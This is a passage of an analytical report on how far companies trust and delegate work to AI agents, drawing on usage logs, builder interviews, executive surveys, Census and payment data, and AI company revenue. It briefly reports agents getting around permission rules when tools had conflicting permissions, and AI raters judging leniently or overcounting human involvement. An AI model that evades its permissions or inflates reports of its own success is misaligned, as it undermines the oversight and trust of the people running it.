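Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's point that an agent lacks the knowledge an employee picks up on the job. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that stops when it is unsure saves the user some checking if it stops at the right moments, but McCain and colleagues could not establish whether it does.

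They also describe a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than users allow them. They compare METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. They acknowledge that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's hours are human working time. Users may also have had good reason to hold back or stop agents early, since agents at OpenAI in March failed on most tasks of two hours or more.

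Later data show heavier use but do not show whether users trust agents more. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users now spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A user could spend those hours approving every action or barely supervising the agent.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

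Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code more independence between August and December 2025. The average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself rated how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded.

By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to an October securities filing that the news site Infobae reported on. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The share of code is a poor measure of delegation, since Claude could write every line while an engineer directed and approved each change.

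The 45-fold increase in code is more revealing, because engineers cannot be reading all of it as carefully as they once read each other's. In the cost model, reviewing a task takes an eighth as long as doing it, so checking 45 times as much code would take each engineer more than five times as long as writing code took in 2024. AI may write longer programs than people do for the same job, which would lower the figure. Even so, Anthropic must be relying heavily on automated tests and AI reviewers, or accepting more code that nobody has read closely.

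Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is closer to a measure of delegation. In September, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and AI raters can be lenient, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was.

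METR examined Anthropic from outside, with access to internal data, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* covers the results (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. The estimate makes it hard to dismiss the company's figures as marketing, but research can speed up without agents working unsupervised.

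### What carries over to other companies

AI companies have most of what other companies are said to lack: early access to the best models, staff who understand them, cheap computing and managers who want the technology to succeed. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, which is strong evidence that organisation is not the only obstacle. Even a well-prepared company with similar open-ended technical work would have good reason to supervise its agents closely.

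The records are a poorer guide to routine work. A new invoice usually resembles earlier ones more than a new training method resembles the previous one, so an agent that fails at research may still process invoices well. The records also probably overstate how willing other companies should be to accept errors. A failed experiment usually wastes some of OpenAI's computing time, but a wrong insurance decision can leave a customer without cover.

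From Anthropic's data on its business customers, McCain and colleagues sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions agents take, such as running a program or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude made these classifications and tended to overcount human involvement, although customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

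Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but an agent may take many actions to finish one job. At that rate, a job of 125 actions would include one irreversible action on average. The figure also partly reflects what customers use agents for, since most steps in software work are easy to undo. McCain and colleagues expect trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

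Research groups outside the AI companies have already run into this difficulty. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, an agent rebuilt a widely used program that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 yeast fragments, and they agreed more than 99.8% of the time. Across the projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct, and much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to checking it.

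## Interviews and surveys: what companies say they allow agents to do

Few companies outside the AI industry publish records of how well their agents work. Researchers, consultants and software sellers have instead asked people what they let agents do and why they don't allow more. The engineers who build agents describe tight limits and trouble verifying results. Executives' answers depend heavily on the question. In surveys from November 2026, the share of respondents whose companies let AI act without a person's approval ranged from 10% to more than half.

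### How builders limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most of the percentages come from far fewer answers.

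Sixty people reported how many steps their agent could take before it needed input from a user. The limit was ten or fewer for 68% of them, and four or fewer for 47%. Of the 31 people who answered a question about how they check quality, 74% used human review and 52% had a language model judge the output. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% is the share of teams that use human review, not the share of checking that people do. The top difficulty was "core technical performance", which 11 of 29 respondents ranked first. That category includes reliability, but also speed and computing costs. Only one respondent ranked transparency and governance first.

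The interviews explain how unreliable agents reach production at all. Teams mostly restrict what an agent can damage:

- Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates failures in an online service and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out.
- Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system. One agent rewrites old code there, and the team adopts the changes only after automatic checks.
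- One team put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the live system, so the agent never acts on that system directly.
- One team gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. This was hard to enforce, because agents could get around the rules when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for instance, looks up the coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but cannot change the plan. Many companies start by having their own staff use the agent, because employees can catch mistakes before a customer sees them.

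In the cost model, these restrictions mainly reduce the loss from an uncaught failure. Some teams also reduce the amount of review. They have a language model score its confidence in each result, send the doubtful ones to an expert and check a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because some agents are no less confident when they are wrong, as the Princeton group found.

A better model does not automatically improve an agent already in production. Teams tune their instructions and tests to one model's behavior, and these can stop working with a newer model, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. A record like Mythos Preview's might therefore take months to affect such a company, even if its managers found it convincing.

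The sample favours agents that reached users, and Pan and colleagues found many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks. The question about steps is also ambiguous, because respondents would presumably give the same answer for an agent that finishes a job in six steps and waits for the next request as for one that has to stop for approval after six. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are now well behind the best.

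### Twelve companies that develop software

For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced practice it had built into its regular work.

| Level | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
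| 1 | The company provides AI assistants, with some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2 | Agents are responsible for specific, limited tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Agents divide up work across stages of development, directed by people | 1 |
| 4 | Agents produce complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had let agents do more in experiments than in regular work. These are the most informative cases because each company had an agent that could do a task and still chose not to rely on it.

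One company works under safety regulation. Its experimental agents analyzed possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements, with a person involved only in the final evaluation. The company could not use the agents for safety work because such work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the agents did not behave the same way every time. Another company uses its own programming languages and hardware, which the models know little about. Confidentiality also limited it to weaker models that it could host itself. It nevertheless used agents to review code and reported that fixing bugs now took hours instead of days or weeks.

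At the Level 1 companies, employees often had to re-explain the context each time they used an assistant. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging the AI's code. One company avoided AI for embedded code, the software inside physical devices, because reviewing and debugging it was too difficult. A participant called the comparison between agents and developers unfair, "since the agents do not have all the information".

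The Level 3 company ran its systems on a single cloud platform and had little old software to work around. That probably helped it get further, which supports the organisational explanation. But people there still had to judge whether the output did what the company wanted. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues conclude that two problems reinforce each other: agents lack some of the information they need, and no automatic test can confirm that a result matches what somebody intended. Better documentation would help much more with the first problem than the second.

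Twelve companies are too few to estimate how common each level is, and four large companies had only one participant each. The study also covers only software development, where checking is easier than in most office work.

### What executives mean by trust

For *From the Edge to the Core*, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, the magazine's commercial research unit, surveyed 603 members of the magazine's audience in July 2025. All took part in technology decisions at organisations that had at least considered AI agents. When asked about their organisation's "current level of trust in agentic AI", only 6% chose full trust to handle core processes from end to end without supervision. Another 43% said their organisation trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39% with supervised uses or complex work outside the core, and 8% said it did not trust them for business operations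 at all.

The top option set a very high standard. One of its examples was the whole purchasing process, from finding a supplier to making the final payment. Many companies don't let any one employee do all of that, to guard against fraud. A company could therefore treat an agent exactly as it treats a trusted purchasing manager and still not be among the 6%.

This also explains how 72% of the same respondents could agree that the benefits of agents outweighed the risks. Most were using or considering agents for limited work, where agents can be useful without risking large losses. The software company Amplitude, for example, started its IT agent on seven simple jobs, such as adding people to online teams. Those jobs made up 40% of its support requests.

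Respondents could also choose up to three challenges from a list of 16. Cybersecurity and privacy came first, at 31%, followed by output quality at 23% and business processes that were not ready for automation at 22%. "Lack of trust in agentic AI" came tenth.

Other surveys found much lower or much higher distrust. In August 2025 The Information, a technology news site, surveyed 281 of its readers for an article labelled as partner content and featuring an Amazon executive. Only 15% named a lack of belief or trust among company leaders as a top barrier to adopting agents, but the vast majority named reliability and accuracy when asked about their concerns over bringing agents into the workforce. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* describes a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Nearly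 75% of data leaders called trust their biggest obstacle. In the same poll, 86% relied on agents every day, but only 11% thought agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance.

These respondents probably used "trust" in different senses. It can mean a general attitude to the technology, a belief that its answers are correct, or a willingness to let it act alone. An executive can, without contradiction, be enthusiastic about agents, know that they make mistakes, and refuse to let them hire anyone.

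For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025, mostly through a survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. No AI seller was behind the research, which asked about AI in general rather than agents. Firms of all sizes that had not invested in AI gave similar reasons for not investing. They said that the technology was immature, its capabilities were uncertain, their staff lacked training and they worried about privacy. The first two reasons concern what AI can do, but these firms may know less about AI than firms that had invested in it.

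### Surveys since the Mythos Preview result

No two of these surveys measured trust with the same question in similar groups before and after May 2026. The closest comparison is a pair of surveys by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, each of more than 2,100 senior executives in 20 countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 25% reported significant use of agents by their workforce. By the third quarter, 34% did, according to newmoney's *KPMG*. With samples that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

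Companies can use agents more without trusting them more, for example when a supplier adds agents to software they already have. The increase also can't be attributed to METR's result, because several new models came out between the two surveys and hardly any of the companies could buy Mythos Preview.

The consulting firm McKinsey also found more use of agents, mainly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were "scaling" agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey collected the 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, so some people answered before METR published its result and others only days later. Agents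 were still uncommon in any single function. The highest figure was 12%, in IT, compared with a maximum of 10% in McKinsey's survey (2025).

Surveys about letting agents act alone give very different results. Shortly before METR's announcement, the outsourcing company Genpact published a survey of 545 senior executives, conducted with HFS Research. Only 22% of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy, and nearly 80% kept a person in charge of final approval for most actions, according to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*.

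In May, Sapio Research surveyed 4,200 people in nine markets for TeamViewer, which sells software for remote IT support. CIO Dive reports that only 11% were comfortable with AI taking actions they had not reviewed and approved. TeamViewer's *75% of employees use AI daily, but 61% want human oversight* (2026) reports that 61% prefer oversight before AI acts, but Compare the Cloud's *Most workers use AI daily but won't hand over the controls* reports that the same 61% prefer that AI take no independent action at all. IT decision-makers were among the most willing to delegate, and they usually have more say over company policy than other employees.

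Three more surveys came out in November and December. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, surveyed more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries. According to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of the five kinds of AI it asked about, more than half said their teams' systems could work within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% of organisations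 let agents make or approve important business decisions.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genpact, in Express Computer | Organisations comfortable giving agents broad autonomy | 22% |
| TeamViewer, in CIO Dive | People comfortable with AI taking actions they have not reviewed | 11% |
| Tata, in Sostav | Organisations where agents decide in several functions without approval | 10% |
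| Vanson Bourne, in Help Net Security | Managers whose teams' AI can act without routine review or approval | 54–59% |
| EY | Organisations where agents make or approve important decisions | 41% |

The survey questions differ too much for the results to show whether trust in agents rose or fell after May. Tata's 10% is less than half of Genpact's 22%, and EY's 41% is nearly double Genpact's figure. But Tata counted only companies that had given agents authority in several functions, while one kind of decision was enough for EY. Vanson Bourne's five categories included robotic process automation, which typically follows a fixed script, such as copying figures from one form to another. Companies let such programs run unattended long before language models existed.

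Even careful researchers define "agent" loosely. Pan and colleagues invited people to answer about any system they would personally call an agent or an assistant. "Use" can also mean anything from having an agent search documents, which 83% of the organisations EY surveyed do, to what McKinsey calls "scaling" agents.

EY's figures also suggest that some companies trust agents to do things they don't let them do. Among the 6% of organisations that can monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. That works out to about 34% of all organisations, but only 21% let agents initiate financial transactions. If EY asked everyone both questions, some companies that trust agents with payments have not let them make any, so something other than trust must be holding them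 back.

### Who pays for the surveys

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI, advice about it, or tools for controlling it. Companies that sell these tools benefit if buyers think agents are dangerous and that other companies already use them, so their surveys may exaggerate both problems and adoption.

A survey's results depend partly on how it defines a problem. According to EY, 99% of organisations had an agent issue or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene. That figure includes wrong actions that somebody blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity. By the same definition, a finance department would have an issue every time a manager returned an expense claim, and nearly every company would report one.

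IBM, which sells software for governing AI, surveyed 2,000 technology chiefs and found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in a year, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. IBM counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About 17% of the incidents took more than four hours to contain, or roughly nine serious incidents per organisation. That number is more useful, but nobody can tell whether nine is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents did. IBM also found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls into their AI systems, though this may just be because those organisations are better run.

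Some questions are also easy to agree with. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Few managers would say their controls are perfect, so the figure is weak evidence that current controls are inadequate.

*Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey. In a foreword to the survey report, a Workato executive cites the 6% as evidence of a "profound trust gap" and recommends "enterprise orchestration", the kind of product Workato sells. The sponsorship does not make the answers false, and the full report includes the less alarming ones. But the headline used the 6% figure rather than distrust's tenth place on the list of challenges.

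### Gains that executives report

Most companies that use agents report modest gains, though they should report large ones if other companies are holding back from useful agents. In the Harvard Business Review survey, 67% of respondents expected agents to improve efficiency, but only 40% of those using or piloting them said this had happened. For cost savings, the figures were 62% and 33%. Part of the gap exists because many of the pilots had only recently started.

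KPMG's survey of 400 American chief executives, published in October 2026, comes closest to covering the large companies Pethokoukis wrote about. Of those surveyed, 39% reported significant improvements from agents, 43% moderate effects in particular applications, and 9% called agents transformative, according to InfoCom's *Οι AI agents αποδίδουν, αλλά λίγοι Αμερικανοί CEOs βλέπουν ριζικές αλλαγές* (2026). The head of KPMG's American firm blamed business processes that companies had not updated for decades. KPMG sells advice on updating them, but he also said people must check agents' work because agents make mistakes.

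Individuals report bigger gains from AI than companies do. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also perceived larger productivity gains than their own revenue and employment figures showed, which implied a gain of about 0.6% in 2025. Some benefits may not have reached revenue yet, and people may also overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

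*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey with no commercial sponsor, found that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the past three years. Researchers from institutions including the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, before the agents of 2026 came out. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

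Small gains fit each explanation for companies' hesitation. Agents that often fail save little, but good agents can also save little if somebody has to check their work or if they handle only one step of an old process. McKinsey's most successful respondents were more likely to have redesigned their workflows, but they may differ from the rest in many other ways. The randomised experiment with startups is much better evidence that learning to reorganise work increases the gains.

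### Distrust or sensible supervision

Builders say they hold back because agents' output is unreliable and hard to check, while executives more often cite security, regulation and unprepared processes. Genpact concluded that the main barriers were "not technical" and listed regulatory exposure, damage to reputation, lack of explainability and unclear accountability.

Much of this disagreement is about wording. A company that worries about regulators or its reputation is worried about answering for an agent's mistakes. If agents made almost no mistakes, or if the mistakes were easy to catch, most of that worry would go away. When EY offered "agent reliability or judgment" as an answer, 55% of respondents put it among their top three barriers. Security is a partial exception, since even an agent that works perfectly needs access to confidential data.

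On balance, the answers favour the first two explanations together, that agents make mistakes and that checking for them is expensive. The builders' answers deserve the most weight because they set the limits and know why. Organisational problems are the next best supported explanation. Unprepared processes were the most common obstacle Genpact found, at 33%, and were nearly level with output quality in the Harvard Business Review survey. General distrust of agents has the weakest support, though Dataiku's poll is the main exception.

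Supervising an imperfect agent in short runs can take less of a reviewer's time than checking its work only at the end. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If a person checks after every ten steps and sends the agent back to redo any batch that contains a mistake, the job needs about 6.1 checks on average. If the person checks only at the end and the agent has to redo the whole job after a mistake, it needs about 2.7 checks. The long run saves the reviewer time unless checking 50 steps takes more than 2.2 times as long as checking ten. It may not take that long for code that automatic tests can check, but it probably takes about five times as long for a contract that a lawyer has to read line by line, so short runs would save the lawyer a lot of time. This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake and that the agent's own time doesn't matter.

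The builders' other answers fit this reading better than distrust, because they suggest that builders like the agents they restrict. Among those who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Interviewed teams said that an agent taking several minutes was still ten times faster than a person.

Even if an agent got each step right 99.8% of the time, the long run would save the reviewer time only if the final check took no more than 4.6 times as long as checking ten steps. That limit can never exceed five, however good the agent becomes. So if checking time grows in proportion to the amount of work, a company that still checks everything has no reason to allow longer runs. Pan and colleagues also suggest that human oversight may last as a deliberate design choice.

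## Adoption statistics and spending: what companies do

By October 2026, more than half of the American businesses in the payment data of Ramp, a corporate card company, were paying for AI. In the government's survey that summer, about one in five businesses was using it. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Companies' bills are harder to exaggerate than their answers to a consultant's survey, but neither bills nor adoption rates normally show whether anyone checks an agent's work.

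### What counts as use

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 19.8% for the period that ended on 3 May, five days before METR published its result for Mythos Preview. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and under 20% among those with four or fewer. About 14% of retailers used AI, compared with 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

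A yes can mean only that someone drafted a few emails with a chatbot, but the survey also misses some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It also found that some workers used AI at firms that hadn't formally adopted it. At a company with 20,000 staff, the person filling in the form may not know who uses AI, so 37% is probably too low for the large companies Pethokoukis wrote about. The same study found rates of 50–60% at very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

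The wording of the question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple jobs such as drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the last answers to that question that the employment-weighted rate, which counts bigger firms more, was 11%. The new question produced a weighted rate of 32% within weeks, and use is very unlikely to have tripled that fast.

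Ramp avoids the wording problem by counting any business that pays for an AI product during the month. This method misses free tools and AI built into other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, and Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American business. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues found a much higher rate, 78% of American firms, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), but that survey also counted older uses such as processing data with machine learning. The table compares four estimates from roughly the same winter, and its payment figure comes from Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

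| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old Census question, in Mint | Use in producing goods or services, weighted by employment | 11% |
| New Census question, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Use in any business function, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 45% |
| Executive survey, in @IT | Use of any AI technology | 78% |

### Agents and chat tools

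None of these rates separates agents from chat tools. The Census Bureau's closest measure is a set of extra questions, asked between November 2025 and February 2026, about how AI affects people's tasks. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. The remaining third or so, 6% of all firms, may have handed a task over completely. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, according to the researchers' summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

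These figures are a rough guide to how much work companies delegate to agents. A manager might describe an agent that writes code overnight as helping the programmers, and a firm can use AI that is not an agent to take over a task. Only about 10% of businesses responded, before most of the agents of 2026 came out.

Newer survey data cover agent use more directly, but only among small businesses. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Among those users, 86% had standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT but only 18% had agents, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports. About 15% of all respondents therefore had agents, in a sample of owners who had signed up for business training.

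The polling company Ipsos asked small-business workers who use AI what they mainly use it for. The most common answer, at 64%, was personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising. Only 6% said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. The 6% figure measures delegation more closely than anything in the official data, and it is far below any adoption rate.

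### Companies are buying

Anthropic's sales are evidence against the idea that companies distrust agents. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune. Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 950 a year earlier.

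Existing customers also spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that this means a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends $900, even after allowing for those who cut back or left. Over the same year, the company's 12-month revenue rose by about 1,200%, to 13 times its earlier level. If the two figures cover the same customers and periods, existing customers account for two-thirds of the growth. Few of them would have increased their spending this much if using the product had led them to distrust it.

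Much of this money probably pays for agents. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue came from customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Agents run up usage charges quickly because they work through many steps, but these charges also cover chatbots that companies build on Claude. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year and that enterprises supplied over half of the product's revenue.

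Coding's share of the total is harder to establish, and the best substitute is Ramp's breakdown of AI spending by department. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could classify in October. That figure covers all AI sellers, not just Anthropic, and an engineering budget may pay for a chatbot that another department uses. Still, most of the money seems to come from the field where agents are most capable and automatic tests make their work easiest to check. This pattern would result if companies bought agents where the agents worked and could be checked, and held back elsewhere.

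Ethan Mollick describes agents spreading much more evenly across departments. According to Goryachev's summary in *The Twilight of the Chatbots, Seen From Inside the Fortune 100*, Mollick draws on a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which found that OpenAI's legal and personnel departments had adopted agents at nearly the same rate as its engineers. Mollick warns that nobody has independently replicated the findings and that they may not apply to ordinary companies. A lawyer who uses an agent once a week also counts the same in an adoption rate as a programmer who runs several all day, so engineers could still do most of the spending. Goryachev, who advises large companies, knows some where a chatbot pilot from 18 months ago still hasn't cleared legal review. The obstacle there is organisational, since a chatbot pilot doesn't depend on how well agents work.

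### What a bill leaves out

Anthropic's revenue from Claude Code doesn't show how much work companies delegate to it. One company might spend $10,000 a month while its programmers approve every change. Another might spend the same amount but delegate the work, letting agents run overnight and using automatic tests to choose which changes to keep.

More reliable agents could reduce spending. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour tasks. At that rate, a company that reruns a failed task until it succeeds needs about 2.2 attempts on average. At 80% it needs 1.25, which cuts the cost of the same work by more than 40% if each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success.

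Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant as saying that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and the client is anonymous, but the amount equals more than 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). A company in that position may restrict its agents because of the bill, even if it trusts them.

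Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. In October the median firm in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) found a similar ratio, more than 600 to one, in July. At the cost model's $100 an hour, $16.32 would pay for about ten minutes of an employee's time each month, and $10,200 for 102 hours.

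With spending this concentrated, total revenue is a poor measure of what most companies do. Revenue would rise by 80% if only the top 1% doubled their spending, but by just 20% if only the other 99% did. Anthropic's growth is therefore good evidence that some companies have come to rely heavily on AI, but weak evidence of how much a typical insurer or retailer relies on it.

OpenAI's recent slowdown does not show that companies are losing confidence in agents. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That figure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, and includes consumers as well as companies.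 People familiar with the matter largely blamed the slowdown on a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

Falling prices can also hide growing use. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21% in a month. A seller whose prices fell that much would have to sell about 27% more tokens to earn the same usage revenue.

### Returns on what companies bought

Olson (2026), in the column *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, cites a review by the research firm Gartner in which less than 10% of businesses' agent deployments led to a "robust" return on investment. She does not say how many deployments Gartner reviewed or how large a return had to be to count as robust. The rest did not necessarily fail, since they might include deployments that earned a modest return or had only just started.

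Gartner also found that agents work best on very specific tasks, such as matching invoices with purchase orders. Olson asks whether cheaper, traditional software could do those tasks. If it can, a company may sensibly turn down an agent that works well, for reasons unrelated to trust.

Economists have measured returns more carefully for AI in general than for agents. Rinehart describes a 2026 working paper on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Firms that adopt AI may already have been more productive, so the researchers used adoption rates at comparable American firms to estimate the effect on European ones. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Medium and large firms received most of the benefit, and the effect at small firms was not statistically significant.

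An extra percentage point of spending on employee training raised the gain more than twice as much as an extra point on software. This is some of the better evidence that organisation limits what companies get from AI. But the 4% gain is an average across firms using all kinds of AI, so it doesn't measure what a company would gain by letting agents work unsupervised.

### Before and after May 2026

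The official figures show no sign that adoption grew faster after 8 May, as it should have if METR's result had persuaded many companies. Around the turn of the year, before METR tested Mythos Preview, the firms in the Census survey expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. In July it was 21.7%, up from 17.7% in January, according to WeWork's analysis of the data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). Firms' expectations were also accurate in 2025, when adoption at the end of June matched what they had expected in January, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

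In August, AI adoption was about 20% among the smallest firms and above a third among the largest, much as in May (Poleg, 2026, *AI adoption by firm size*).

Ramp's payment data show a similar trend. The share of businesses paying for AI was 45% in November 2025, 50.6% in April 2026 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, 2026) and 56.8% in October. It rose by about 1.1 percentage points a month before METR's result and 1.0 after it. The comparison is approximate because Ramp's sample grew from more than 50,000 businesses to the more than 85,000 reported in Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

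Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly after METR's result than before it. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and then by another 47% in the third. The surge also began too early for the result to have caused it. The number of businesses paying Anthropic began growing much faster in early 2026, according to the FRED Blog.

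An effect could exist without appearing in these figures. Large companies take months to approve new software, and a company that already paid for Claude could start delegating work without changing its adoption status. But even a clear jump after May would have been hard to attribute to one benchmark result. Newer models would be a likelier cause, as with the rise in KPMG's surveys, and token prices also fell 41% between March and September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

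Companies seem to respond to better models once they can buy them. Ramp observed that adoption rose quickly in 2025 alongside a large improvement in the models, then levelled off in November as the effect of that improvement faded. The timing is only suggestive, but it fits Pethokoukis's narrow claim that a record will not persuade companies "by itself", and it is evidence against any broader claim that companies ignore what AI can do.

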